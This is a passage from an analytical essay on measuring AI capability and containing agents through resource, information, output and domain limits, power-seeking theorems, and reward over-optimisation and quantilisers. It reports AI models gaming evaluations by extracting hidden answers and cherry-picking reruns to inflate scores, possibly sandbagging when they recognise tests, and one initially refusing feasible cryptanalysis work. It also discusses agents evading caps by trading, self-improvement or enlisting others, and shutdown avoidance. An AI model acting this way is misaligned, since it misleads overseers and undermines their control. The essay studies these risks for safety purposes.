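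Zhu also tried leaving out tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A test can therefore rank models reliably and still give a poor estimate of how fast efficiency is rising.

A public competition comes closer to measuring computation. Entrants train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed standard as quickly as they can on the same hardware. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that 77 records since May 2024 have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a 32-fold speedup. Some of the speedup comes from keeping the chips busier, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Methods that suit a small model also may not suit a large one.

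Task success per unit of energy would be a cleaner measure of efficiency than success per dollar, because prices include a profit margin. But someone who uses a model over the internet sees only the price, not how much electricity an answer took. Like any ratio of output to resources, success per joule could also give a higher score to a system that uses little energy but can't solve the harder problems.

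### What known budgets bought

In a few cases we know both what an AI system achieved and roughly what that cost. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working as a team of agents under one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

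HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but had not shown whether finding one was feasible. One agent considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was sound. It cuts the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break.

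The smallest version lost 26 bits of security in the cryptographic sense, but bits of optimisation depend on the chance that somebody would have found the attack anyway. Suppose another two years of review would have had an even chance of finding it. The chance in any 60 hours would then be about 1 in 420, so Claude would score 8.7 bits. Over ten years, reviewers would have a 97% chance of finding it, so Claude would score only 0.05 bits against that deadline.

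*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. This suggests that Claude's advantage was in searching through and combining known methods. It doesn't lower the score, because the reviewers had access to the same tools.

Anthropic spent about the same amount on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first declined to look for a faster attack, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. A researcher told it, in effect, that models give up on this problem too easily, and Claude rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. With much the same resources as before, the same model then found a publishable attack that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still far too slow to use.

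The $100,000 also excludes the several hundred hours Anthropic's researchers spent learning enough to check the AES attack and write it up. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it.

Both projects succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. If a laboratory tries ten such projects and publishes only the one that works, the true cost of a success is ten times the published figure. Anthropic mentions several weaker results but doesn't give the total cost of everything it tried.

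*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two AI models achieved very little with their computing budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars. The models had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training and beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method, and neither had internet access.

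On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. In Owen's longer report (2026), which has the same title, Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%. Even Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already knew.

Both models spent part of their budget making their results look better. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model. This works like the engineer's random search, except that it selects among chance differences. If the random variation in scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. More runs would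 raise the reported result further without improving the method.

Epoch also tested models that had information from the human paper. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised it, and in a separate experiment Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text. None of the three matched the original result, so knowing the answer was not enough without the skill to carry it out.

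This is good evidence that an agent can have ample resources and still make little progress if it uses them inefficiently. It doesn't show how the models would have done with ten times the budget, because Epoch didn't vary the budget. We also can't conclude that AI is efficient at cryptography and inefficient at AI research, because the HAWK project cost far more, used a different model, and had occasional guidance from a person.

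### What a score depends on

A test measures a model together with the set-up it runs in. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from the ARC series of puzzles and games. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. Its score per token therefore rose about 17-fold without any change to the model.

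Feedback can matter as much as memory. In one of Qin and Zhang's experiments, a program proposed protein sequences for a checker to accept or reject. The program's success rate rose from 68% to 98% when the checker also reported which required feature was missing. The average length of the description needed to specify an acceptable protein fell from 403 bits to 28. Most of that reduction came from avoiding failures, because each failure meant spelling out the original protein in full.

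Cheating makes scores still harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

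The right figure depends partly on whose preferences we use. If the model's goal was a high score, breaking into the answers was a success, and a sign of optimisation power that should worry anyone trying to contain the model. The break-in counts as a failure if we want to know whether the model can do the software work.

METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose, so a poor result doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. The AES project shows that a test can miss an ability even without any deception. A tester who stopped after Claude's first attempts would have recorded that it couldn't improve on the known attacks.

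Many tasks have no automatic scorer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on these too. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

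Epoch has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models scored 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in a smaller trial in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons with data on real work inside AI companies, and calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because instructions in real work are vague and much of the relevant information is in colleagues' heads.

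### Do the two factors multiply?

The tests support treating resources and efficiency as distinct. Epoch's models achieved little despite having plenty of computation, and Sol did much better on the ARC puzzles with far fewer tokens.

Tests of AI systems give less support to multiplying resources by efficiency. New computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the price of a fixed result falls 13-fold, so multiplying them would imply that the power of AI grows about 33-fold a year. Time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. The gap doesn't refute multiplying the two, because these figures measure different things. The capacity belongs to the whole industry, the price fall already includes cheaper hardware, and a horizon in human hours isn't a quantity of optimisation.

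Efficiency also changes with the budget, as it did in Qin and Zhang's experiment with story summaries. To find out whether the product holds for a particular agent, we would need to give it the same tasks and tools at many different budgets, because even an accurate single score can't show this.

Most of these tests also fix the agent's resources in advance. METR's horizon, for example, doesn't measure how much money, computing power or help an agent could obtain for itself. Yet an agent might get far more from a small budget by using it to acquire a larger one. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, studied repairs that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That cost is a fair measure of what the model spent, but a working attack could give an agent access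 to other people's computers, and the cost doesn't measure what the agent could do with them.

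## What would have to be limited to contain an agent?

If an agent's power comes from its resources and efficiency, people can try to contain it by capping either one. An agent also needs information about the world, ways to act on it, and a domain to act in, so people can try to limit those too.

A prison applies all five limits to a safe-breaker. The guards take away her drill, which is a resource, and don't let her practise on locks, which would maintain her efficiency. They check her incoming letters for plans of the local bank and her outgoing letters for instructions to her friends. The walls confine her to one building.

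### A cap on resources

Resources are probably the easiest of the five to limit, because you can count an agent's computers or its money without understanding how it thinks. If the agent's efficiency never changes, a cap on its resources also caps its power.

But efficiency usually changes. Suppose an agent may use 100 units of computation a year, and its efficiency doubles every year. After one year, 100 units do as much as 200 would have done at the start, and after three years, as much as 800. To hold the agent's power at its original level, somebody would have to halve the cap every year, to 12.5 units after three years.

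The number of bits an agent gains from the extra work depends on its method, as it did for the engineer with the switches. She would gain only 3 bits if she searched at random, but 700 if she settled one switch with each run on a large enough machine.

A spending cap can erode even faster. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed test result was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that cost about $220,000 would cost $100 three years later. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall, but they weaken a spending cap just as better algorithms do. A limit on a whole society's computation would also weaken at a compounding rate.

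An agent might also outgrow its cap by its own efforts. It could do so by gaining resources, improving itself or enlisting others.

If the cap applies only to what the agent has at the start, the agent can exceed it by trading. An agent that begins with 100 units and makes a profit of 5% a week will have 800 in about ten months. The cap therefore has to apply to what the agent holds or spends, and the period it covers also matters. An agent that may spend 100 units a month can spend 800 over eight months, and if it can save its work, a monthly cap may only delay it.

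An agent can improve itself without extra resources. If it spends 20 of its 100 units of resources finding a method that is twice as efficient, the remaining 80 do the work of 160.

Even if every agent stays within its resource cap, one agent can use more than the cap allows by enlisting others. Suppose eight agents have 100 units each, and one persuades the other seven to work on its project. Up to 800 units now serve a single goal, though rather fewer in practice because the agents have to coordinate. Preventing this would require also counting the help an agent receives, with a rule for telling help from ordinary trade.

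### Holding efficiency fixed

If rising efficiency makes a cap on resources less effective, we could try to stop efficiency from rising. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński describe an agent they call KANSI, short for "known-algorithm non-self-improving". Its builders make it powerful by running known algorithms on a lot of computing power, and they somehow prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents to work for it.

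KANSI could be powerful, because its builders could give it enormous resources. It is attractive for containment because its efficiency should stay roughly where people last measured it, so efficiency gains would not undermine a cap on its resources.

Yudkowsky and Bagiński present KANSI as an exception to what they expect. They think an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will probably have been heavily optimised before anyone switches it on, and that if it hasn't, it will optimise itself afterwards. KANSI has to avoid both. They consider the second harder to prevent, because it seems to need more control over what the agent can do, or an agent that accepts correction.

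Self-modification is also hard to define. An agent that can write down its results and read them later becomes more efficient even if its program never changes. To keep its efficiency fixed, its owner would have to erase its memory after every job, which would make the agent much less useful.

### Would an agent try to get more?

A cap on an agent's resources is easier to enforce if the agent never tries to gain more. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* formalises the argument that many agents would seek power, whatever their goals.

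The paper represents the agent's situation as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step from now is worth 90% of the same reward today. V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that the agent would collect by acting in the best possible way from state s onwards. The definition of power is then

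POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average covers a chosen range of reward functions. We subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for starting where it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A machine that is permanently switched off stays in one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward there. A machine that can choose between two states and remain in either has a POWER of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its POWER is 9/10.

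The theorems compare the options that different actions leave open. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of three rooms, and the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned one to each outcome. In six of the 24 possible assignments, being switched off has the highest reward. In the other 18, an agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run should avoid shutdown. The paper proves more generally that, whatever rewards you start with, at least as many reassignments favour ending up somewhere else as favour any one final state. In Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch you leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's usual score.

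These results concern keeping options open. The paper only conjectures that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. It also assumes a finite world and an agent that acts optimally, and it includes a case in which seeking POWER is suboptimal under most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions, so a few under which the agent can gain a lot can raise it.

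*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that the agent's decisions are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, would redirect the agent towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

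Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that none of this comes close to predicting a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent can likewise find power useful but refuse to pursue it when doing so would harm others too much.

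He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose someone could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Helping is not the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to rank these acts by moral value, but we don't conclude that a decent person will probably mistreat her. Designers don't pick reward functions at random either, so it matters which ones they are likely to choose.

Thorstad's best example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. An agent in Dreamland does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If we replace "switched off" with 97 such states in the example with three rooms, the highest of the 100 rewards falls in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are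 much alike. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown fails too. If the defender instead accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warns that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How often designers would fail depends on engineering, so we can't work it out by counting permutations.

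Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove the more modest result that giving an agent new options can't worsen the best outcome it can achieve, as long as its old options remain available with the same value and no added penalty. For example, a cook who gets an oven can still make everything she used to make on the hob.

But the result doesn't give the cook a reason to buy an oven. The oven may not improve her best dish, or she may not know how to use it. It also costs money and takes up space, whereas the proof assumes that the new options are free. An AI that set out to acquire computers would likewise use up time and might provoke people into stopping it. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that resources are useful for some objectives in some environments, and that an agent won't necessarily accumulate them just because it is capable. They add that a system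 trained with rewards won't necessarily try to maximise those rewards when people use it.

A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will try to exceed its cap, or that it won't. Turner proposes building restraint into the agent by penalising it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. A designer who relies on an external cap should probably choose one that would hold even if the agent tried to exceed it, because it is easier to count an agent's resources than to discover its goals.

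### Information coming in

The guessing game with five binary digits illustrated a theorem that Touchette and Lloyd first published in 2000. It also limits how much an agent can gain from observation. In the notation of Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, slightly simplified, it reads

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

Here ΔH(closed) is how much an agent that observes before acting reduces entropy, ΔH(open) is the most an agent could reduce it without observing, and I is the number of bits observed. Each observed bit can therefore give the agent at most one extra bit of control.

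Their simplest example is like a light that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can leave the light alone or press a button that reverses it. If it can't see the light, neither choice makes the result more predictable. If it can, it presses the button only when the light is on, so the light always ends up off, and one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the button always turned the light off instead, the controller wouldn't need to see anything.

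Touchette and Lloyd explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* why the limit holds. We can group the occasions on which the agent acts by what it did. Within each group it always did the same thing, as a blind agent might, so it can't have removed more uncertainty there than the best blind agent could. Its only advantage is that observation had already narrowed down the starting state, by I bits on average.

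A limit on information is most effective when the agent has to control something unstable. Suppose a robot is balancing a broom on its hand, and the range of positions the broom might be in doubles at every step, which adds one bit of uncertainty. The robot has to observe at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If people allow it less than that, it will lose control of the broom, however strong its motors are.

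But many harmful acts don't need much information. A blindfolded man with a sledgehammer can wreck a kitchen. An agent may also have collected its information before the limit took effect. A burglar who memorised a building's plans last year can use them today, even if she can't see them again.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from predictability to a more general class of costs. The extension brings the analysis closer to ordinary goals, but it doesn't show that limiting an agent's information would limit its power.

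One reason is that the "open" term is larger than it looks. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, points out that the term means the best a blind agent could do from any starting situation, not just the one it is in. One of the guide's examples changes the rules of the guessing game. If the player enters the computer's string of five binary digits, the computer prints five zeros. After a wrong guess, it prints one of the other 31 strings at random.

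Suppose the computer is equally likely to have picked either of two strings, so there is one bit of uncertainty at the start. A player who sees the string can always get the five zeros, which removes that bit. A blind player has to guess, is wrong half the time, and leaves about 2.5 bits more uncertainty than at the start. Here, one bit of information gives 3.5 bits of control. The theorem still holds, because a blind player could get the five zeros every time if the starting string were always the same.

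An agent can gain many more bits of control than it receives bits of information. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a factory that will carry out any instruction 1,000 bits long. An agent that has to guess the password has about one chance in a quadrillion of controlling the factory, while one that knows it can choose among 2^1,000 instructions. The password's 50 bits therefore give the agent 1,000 bits of control, and a guard who only counted incoming bits would miss their importance. To limit power by limiting information, people have to know which facts matter, and they may need to understand the agent's surroundings as well as the agent does.

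### Actions going out

Counting the bits an agent sends out gives a firmer limit. Suppose it sends a k-bit message into a deterministic world, where each message leads to exactly one outcome. The baseline is a message picked at random from the 2^k possible ones.

Whatever outcome the agent brings about, at least one message leads to it. The default probability of an outcome at least that good is therefore at least 1/2^k, so the agent can't score more than k bits.

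For example, an adviser who may only answer yes or no to 20 questions can score at most 20 bits, because there are only 2^20 possible sets of answers. This is true however clever the adviser is, and even if she learns something new between questions.

We have to count everything about the output that can vary. If the adviser can give a single yes or no in any one of 1,024 seconds, and the timing matters, she has 2,048 possible messages and can score up to 11 bits.

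If chance plays a part, a lucky agent can exceed the limit. Someone who picks one of two lottery tickets sends only 1 bit, but if each ticket has one chance in a million and hers wins, she scores 20 bits. Her expected score is still low. In general, even with chance, the expected score of a k-bit message is less than 1.5 bits above k.

Limiting how many bits an agent can score doesn't limit the harm it can do. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that saves the world in one position and destroys it in the other. An agent that sets the switch scores at most 1 bit compared with a coin toss. A program that picks the best of 2^100 wallpaper patterns could score 100 bits, but the worst it can do is make a room ugly.

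The limit also depends on comparing the agent with random output. Suppose people have left the switch in the safe position, and the chance that anybody would move it without the agent is one in a million. An agent that destroys the world then scores 20 bits compared with its absence, although it has sent only one bit. A cap on output therefore doesn't necessarily cap power measured against the agent's absence, and that comparison usually matters more for containment.

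People who limit an agent's output also need to limit what that output can affect, because the danger of even one bit depends on the equipment connected to it. A yes or no from a program that recommends films will at worst lead someone to watch a bad film, but the same answer could kill someone if it controls a railway signal.

### Limits on the domain

We could instead let an agent be as powerful as we like, but only within a small part of the world. *Domain-limited optimization*, from Altair's research group Dovetail, describes an optimiser that steers things along only some of the dimensions in which the world can change. A lift, for example, can only move you up and down, however powerful its motor is.

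Dovetail hypothesises that people could safely build very powerful optimisers in this way, giving society much of the benefit of AI without a risk to humanity's survival. The page compares optimisation with energy. A power line carries enough energy to kill, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know the electricity will stay in the wires. If people understood optimisers equally well, they might be able to build one that was extremely strong within its domain and know it would stay there.

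The comparison describes the aim well, but it isn't much evidence that anyone can achieve it. Engineers have a theory that predicts where a current will flow, but nobody has an equivalent theory for an agent's optimisation, and Dovetail only speculates that systems theory could supply one. An agent might also look for a way past its limits if its motivation gave it a reason to, which electricity, like the uranium in Fermi's pile, doesn't do.

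How people draw the boundary also matters, because a domain limit restricts what an agent can steer towards, but the side effects depend on what else is connected to that domain. Deep Blue could steer only the pieces on a chessboard. Its victory affected Kasparov's reputation, but the program couldn't have aimed at that or at any other effect beyond the game. A program that trades shares also works in a narrow domain, but its trades could change the value of other people's pensions.

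Dovetail raises the possibility that metastability could temporarily keep an optimiser in its domain. A ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill is metastable, because it stays there until something pushes it over the edge. Metastable states can last an extraordinarily long time, but according to Dovetail they are not very well understood. It would be hard to rely on such a limit without knowing how large a push would end it.

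### What a containment claim has to specify

A claim that an agent is "contained" has to specify which quantity is limited, such as computation, output, optimisation power or harm, before anyone can check it. An agent may stay within its limit for one of these while far exceeding any reasonable limit for another, as the agent with the world-saving switch does when it sends its single bit.

A limit on power or harm also needs a baseline. If an AI helps run an electricity grid, we could compare the number of power cuts with the number we would expect if someone switched the AI off, or if human operators did its job. There might be fewer power cuts than with the AI switched off, but more than with human operators. Both comparisons could be fair, but people who use different ones will disagree about whether the limit holds.

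A claim that a cap contains an agent should specify how long it applies, because a cap of 100 units may be low enough this year and far too high in three years. It should also specify whether the cap is a total or a rate, because an agent allowed 100 units a month has no limit on what it can eventually use.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the limit. Electricity stays in the wires partly because electricians replace worn insulation. For an agent, maintenance means measuring its efficiency, lowering the cap when efficiency rises, counting the help it gets from others, and having the authority to stop it. If the agent does these checks itself, the claim that it is contained is only as reliable as its motives.

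For the AI on the electricity grid, a full claim might be that over the next twelve months it will use no more than 100 units of computation, including any it obtains from others, and will raise the chance of a national power cut by at most one in a million compared with being switched off. The claim might also specify that the grid's owner will check both figures every week and can shut the AI down. The risk figure would be an estimate, and engineers might dispute it. After twelve months, the owner would have to make a new claim, probably with a lower cap.

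## Can an agent be made to optimise less hard?

The limits considered so far all work from outside the agent. A designer could instead build an agent that doesn't look for the best plan. This can produce better results when the agent's goal is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

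### How a higher score can mean a worse result

Suppose a hotel manager wants happy guests and asks a program for the plan that will earn the best review score. Of the 1,000 possible plans, 900 are ordinary, with a review score of 5 and a true value to the manager of 5. Another 99 are real improvements, such as quieter rooms, and get 8 on both. The last plan is to threaten guests who leave bad reviews, which would earn a review score of 10 but has a true value of −100.

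The program draws plans at random, sometimes drawing the same one twice, and keeps the one with the highest review score.

| Plans drawn | Average review score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | −60.3 |

The true value rises at first because a short search mostly finds real improvements. After ten draws, the growing chance of finding the threat outweighs those improvements. The manager can't tell this from the review score, which keeps rising. This proxy is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000, so it works well until the program searches hard enough to find the exception.

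### Over-optimised reward models

AI developers meet this problem when they train language models on people's preferences. They can't ask a person to judge every answer, so they train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push this too far. Because human judgements are expensive, a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human judges and provided the training data for a proxy. The experiments optimised against the proxy using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the hotel program. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model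 itself towards answers that score well. The gold score rose at first, then fell with enough optimisation.

Such experiments usually measure optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. A post on the research, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, warns that this isn't a reliable way to compare optimisation power across methods, because reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Adding a penalty for divergence didn't raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given divergence, so the penalty seems to have had little effect beyond that of stopping training earlier.

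Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. They call the point where the true reward peaks the hacking threshold, and provide a program that looks for it using examples with both proxy and true rewards.

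They also state a theorem that, as the search gets harder, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy scores fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 95th and 99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.24 with one draw, 0.28 with two, 0.24 with five, 0.53 with 30 and almost 0 with 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the much higher second peak.

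The pattern also appears outside best-of-n. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, get worse at high divergence. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters became severely over-optimised at divergences where a smaller and a larger model did not. A developer therefore can't assume that a divergence limit that works for one model will work for another.

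Some remedies change the score instead of stopping the search. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a method that lowers an answer's score when the answer is unlike those the scorer was trained on. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the cautious version kept rising over the range tested.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that

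gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence in natural-logarithm units and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given question. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the second term is 7.6, or about 11 bits. The ceiling on the gain is then 3.9σ, and allowing more divergence doesn't raise it. Doubling the data supports only about one more bit of optimisation. To double the ceiling, a developer would need about eight trillion relevant comparisons.

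Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could produce. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The results are good evidence that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The bell curve also leaves out rare disasters like the threat to the hotel's guests.

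### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. If the hotel manager sets the threshold at a review score of 8, 100 plans pass, and one of them is the threat. If the program considers plans in random order and takes the first that passes, it has a 1% chance of choosing the threat.

A modest threshold makes extreme plans unnecessary but doesn't rule them out, because a satisficer doesn't have to search in random order. A program that starts with the plans that give it the most control over guests could find the threat first and stop there. If the manager raises the threshold to 9, the threat is the only plan that meets it.

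### Choosing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise rule for an agent called a quantiliser, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the probabilities that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their base probabilities. If q is 1, the quantiliser imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the person might do.

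We can derive a limit on the harm it does. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, so it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of 0. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which can be zero but not negative. If we multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions, we get

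expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If people rarely do something terrible, the quantiliser will do it at most 1/q times as often as they do, however badly the designer has specified its goal.

Choosing from the best fraction q of actions, measured against the base distribution, applies log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation, so choosing from the best half applies one bit. Suppose a person's actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. At 10 bits (q = 1/1,024), the quantiliser's risk is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. At 15 bits it is at most 3.3%. At 20 bits the formula gives 105%, so it no longer limits the risk.

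In the hotel example, a quantiliser with q = 1/10 chooses from the top 100 plans. The chance of the threat rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, exactly the tenfold increase the formula allows. The average true value is 6.9, higher than in any row of the table. But with q = 1/100, the chance of the threat is 1 in 10 and the average true value falls to −2.8.

MIRI adds that quantilising is the best strategy for anyone who wants this kind of guarantee. If another strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, the guarantee would fail if all the harm came from that action. A quantiliser does as much as an agent safely can, raising the probabilities of the best actions to this limit and dropping the rest.

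Best-of-n is subject to the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 1/n (1/1,024 for the best of 1,024 answers). An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The falling gold scores are consistent with this bound, which allows expected harm to grow in proportion to n.

A penalty on KL divergence is looser, because it restricts an average over actions instead of the probability of each one. If an agent raises the chance of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves normally, the divergence is less than 0.01 bits, but the risk has grown a thousandfold. A quantiliser would need about 10 bits to increase the risk that much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains why an agent might make such a change. If the errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare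 but not negligible, a slightly higher chance of an enormous error can greatly raise the average score. Training might not find such a policy, and designers can prevent the problem by capping the reward.

### Can anyone supply the base distribution?

The quantiliser's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, then raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

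The obvious approach is to train a program to predict what a trusted person would do. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies the related practice of penalising an AI for departing from such a predictor. It shows that the constraint becomes unreliable if the predictor is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs many hypotheses about the person according to the evidence. In an unfamiliar situation, the evidence doesn't rule out strange behaviour, so the predictor gives some probability to strange actions even if the real person would never take them. The same weakness could affect a quantiliser. If the real chance of a disastrous action is one in a billion but the predictor estimates it at one in 10,000, a 10-bit quantiliser could take that action about 10% of the time.

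Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows when the guarantee covers overall performance. Let k be the average hidden harm (harm the proxy leaves out) in the demonstrations. If the proxy never underestimates an action, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the hotel example, the threat scores 110 more than it is worth and has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, so k is 0.11. With q = 1/10, the average review score is 8.02, so the lower bound is 8.02 − 1.1 = 6.92, which equals the quantiliser's true performance.

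The guarantee fails if ordinary behaviour has large hidden benefits. Suppose a hospital measures its nurses by how many beds they make. Some nurses also talk to patients and save lives by noticing symptoms. A quantiliser that keeps the fastest bed-makers would lose most of this benefit while keeping, or multiplying, the nurses' occasional mistakes. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

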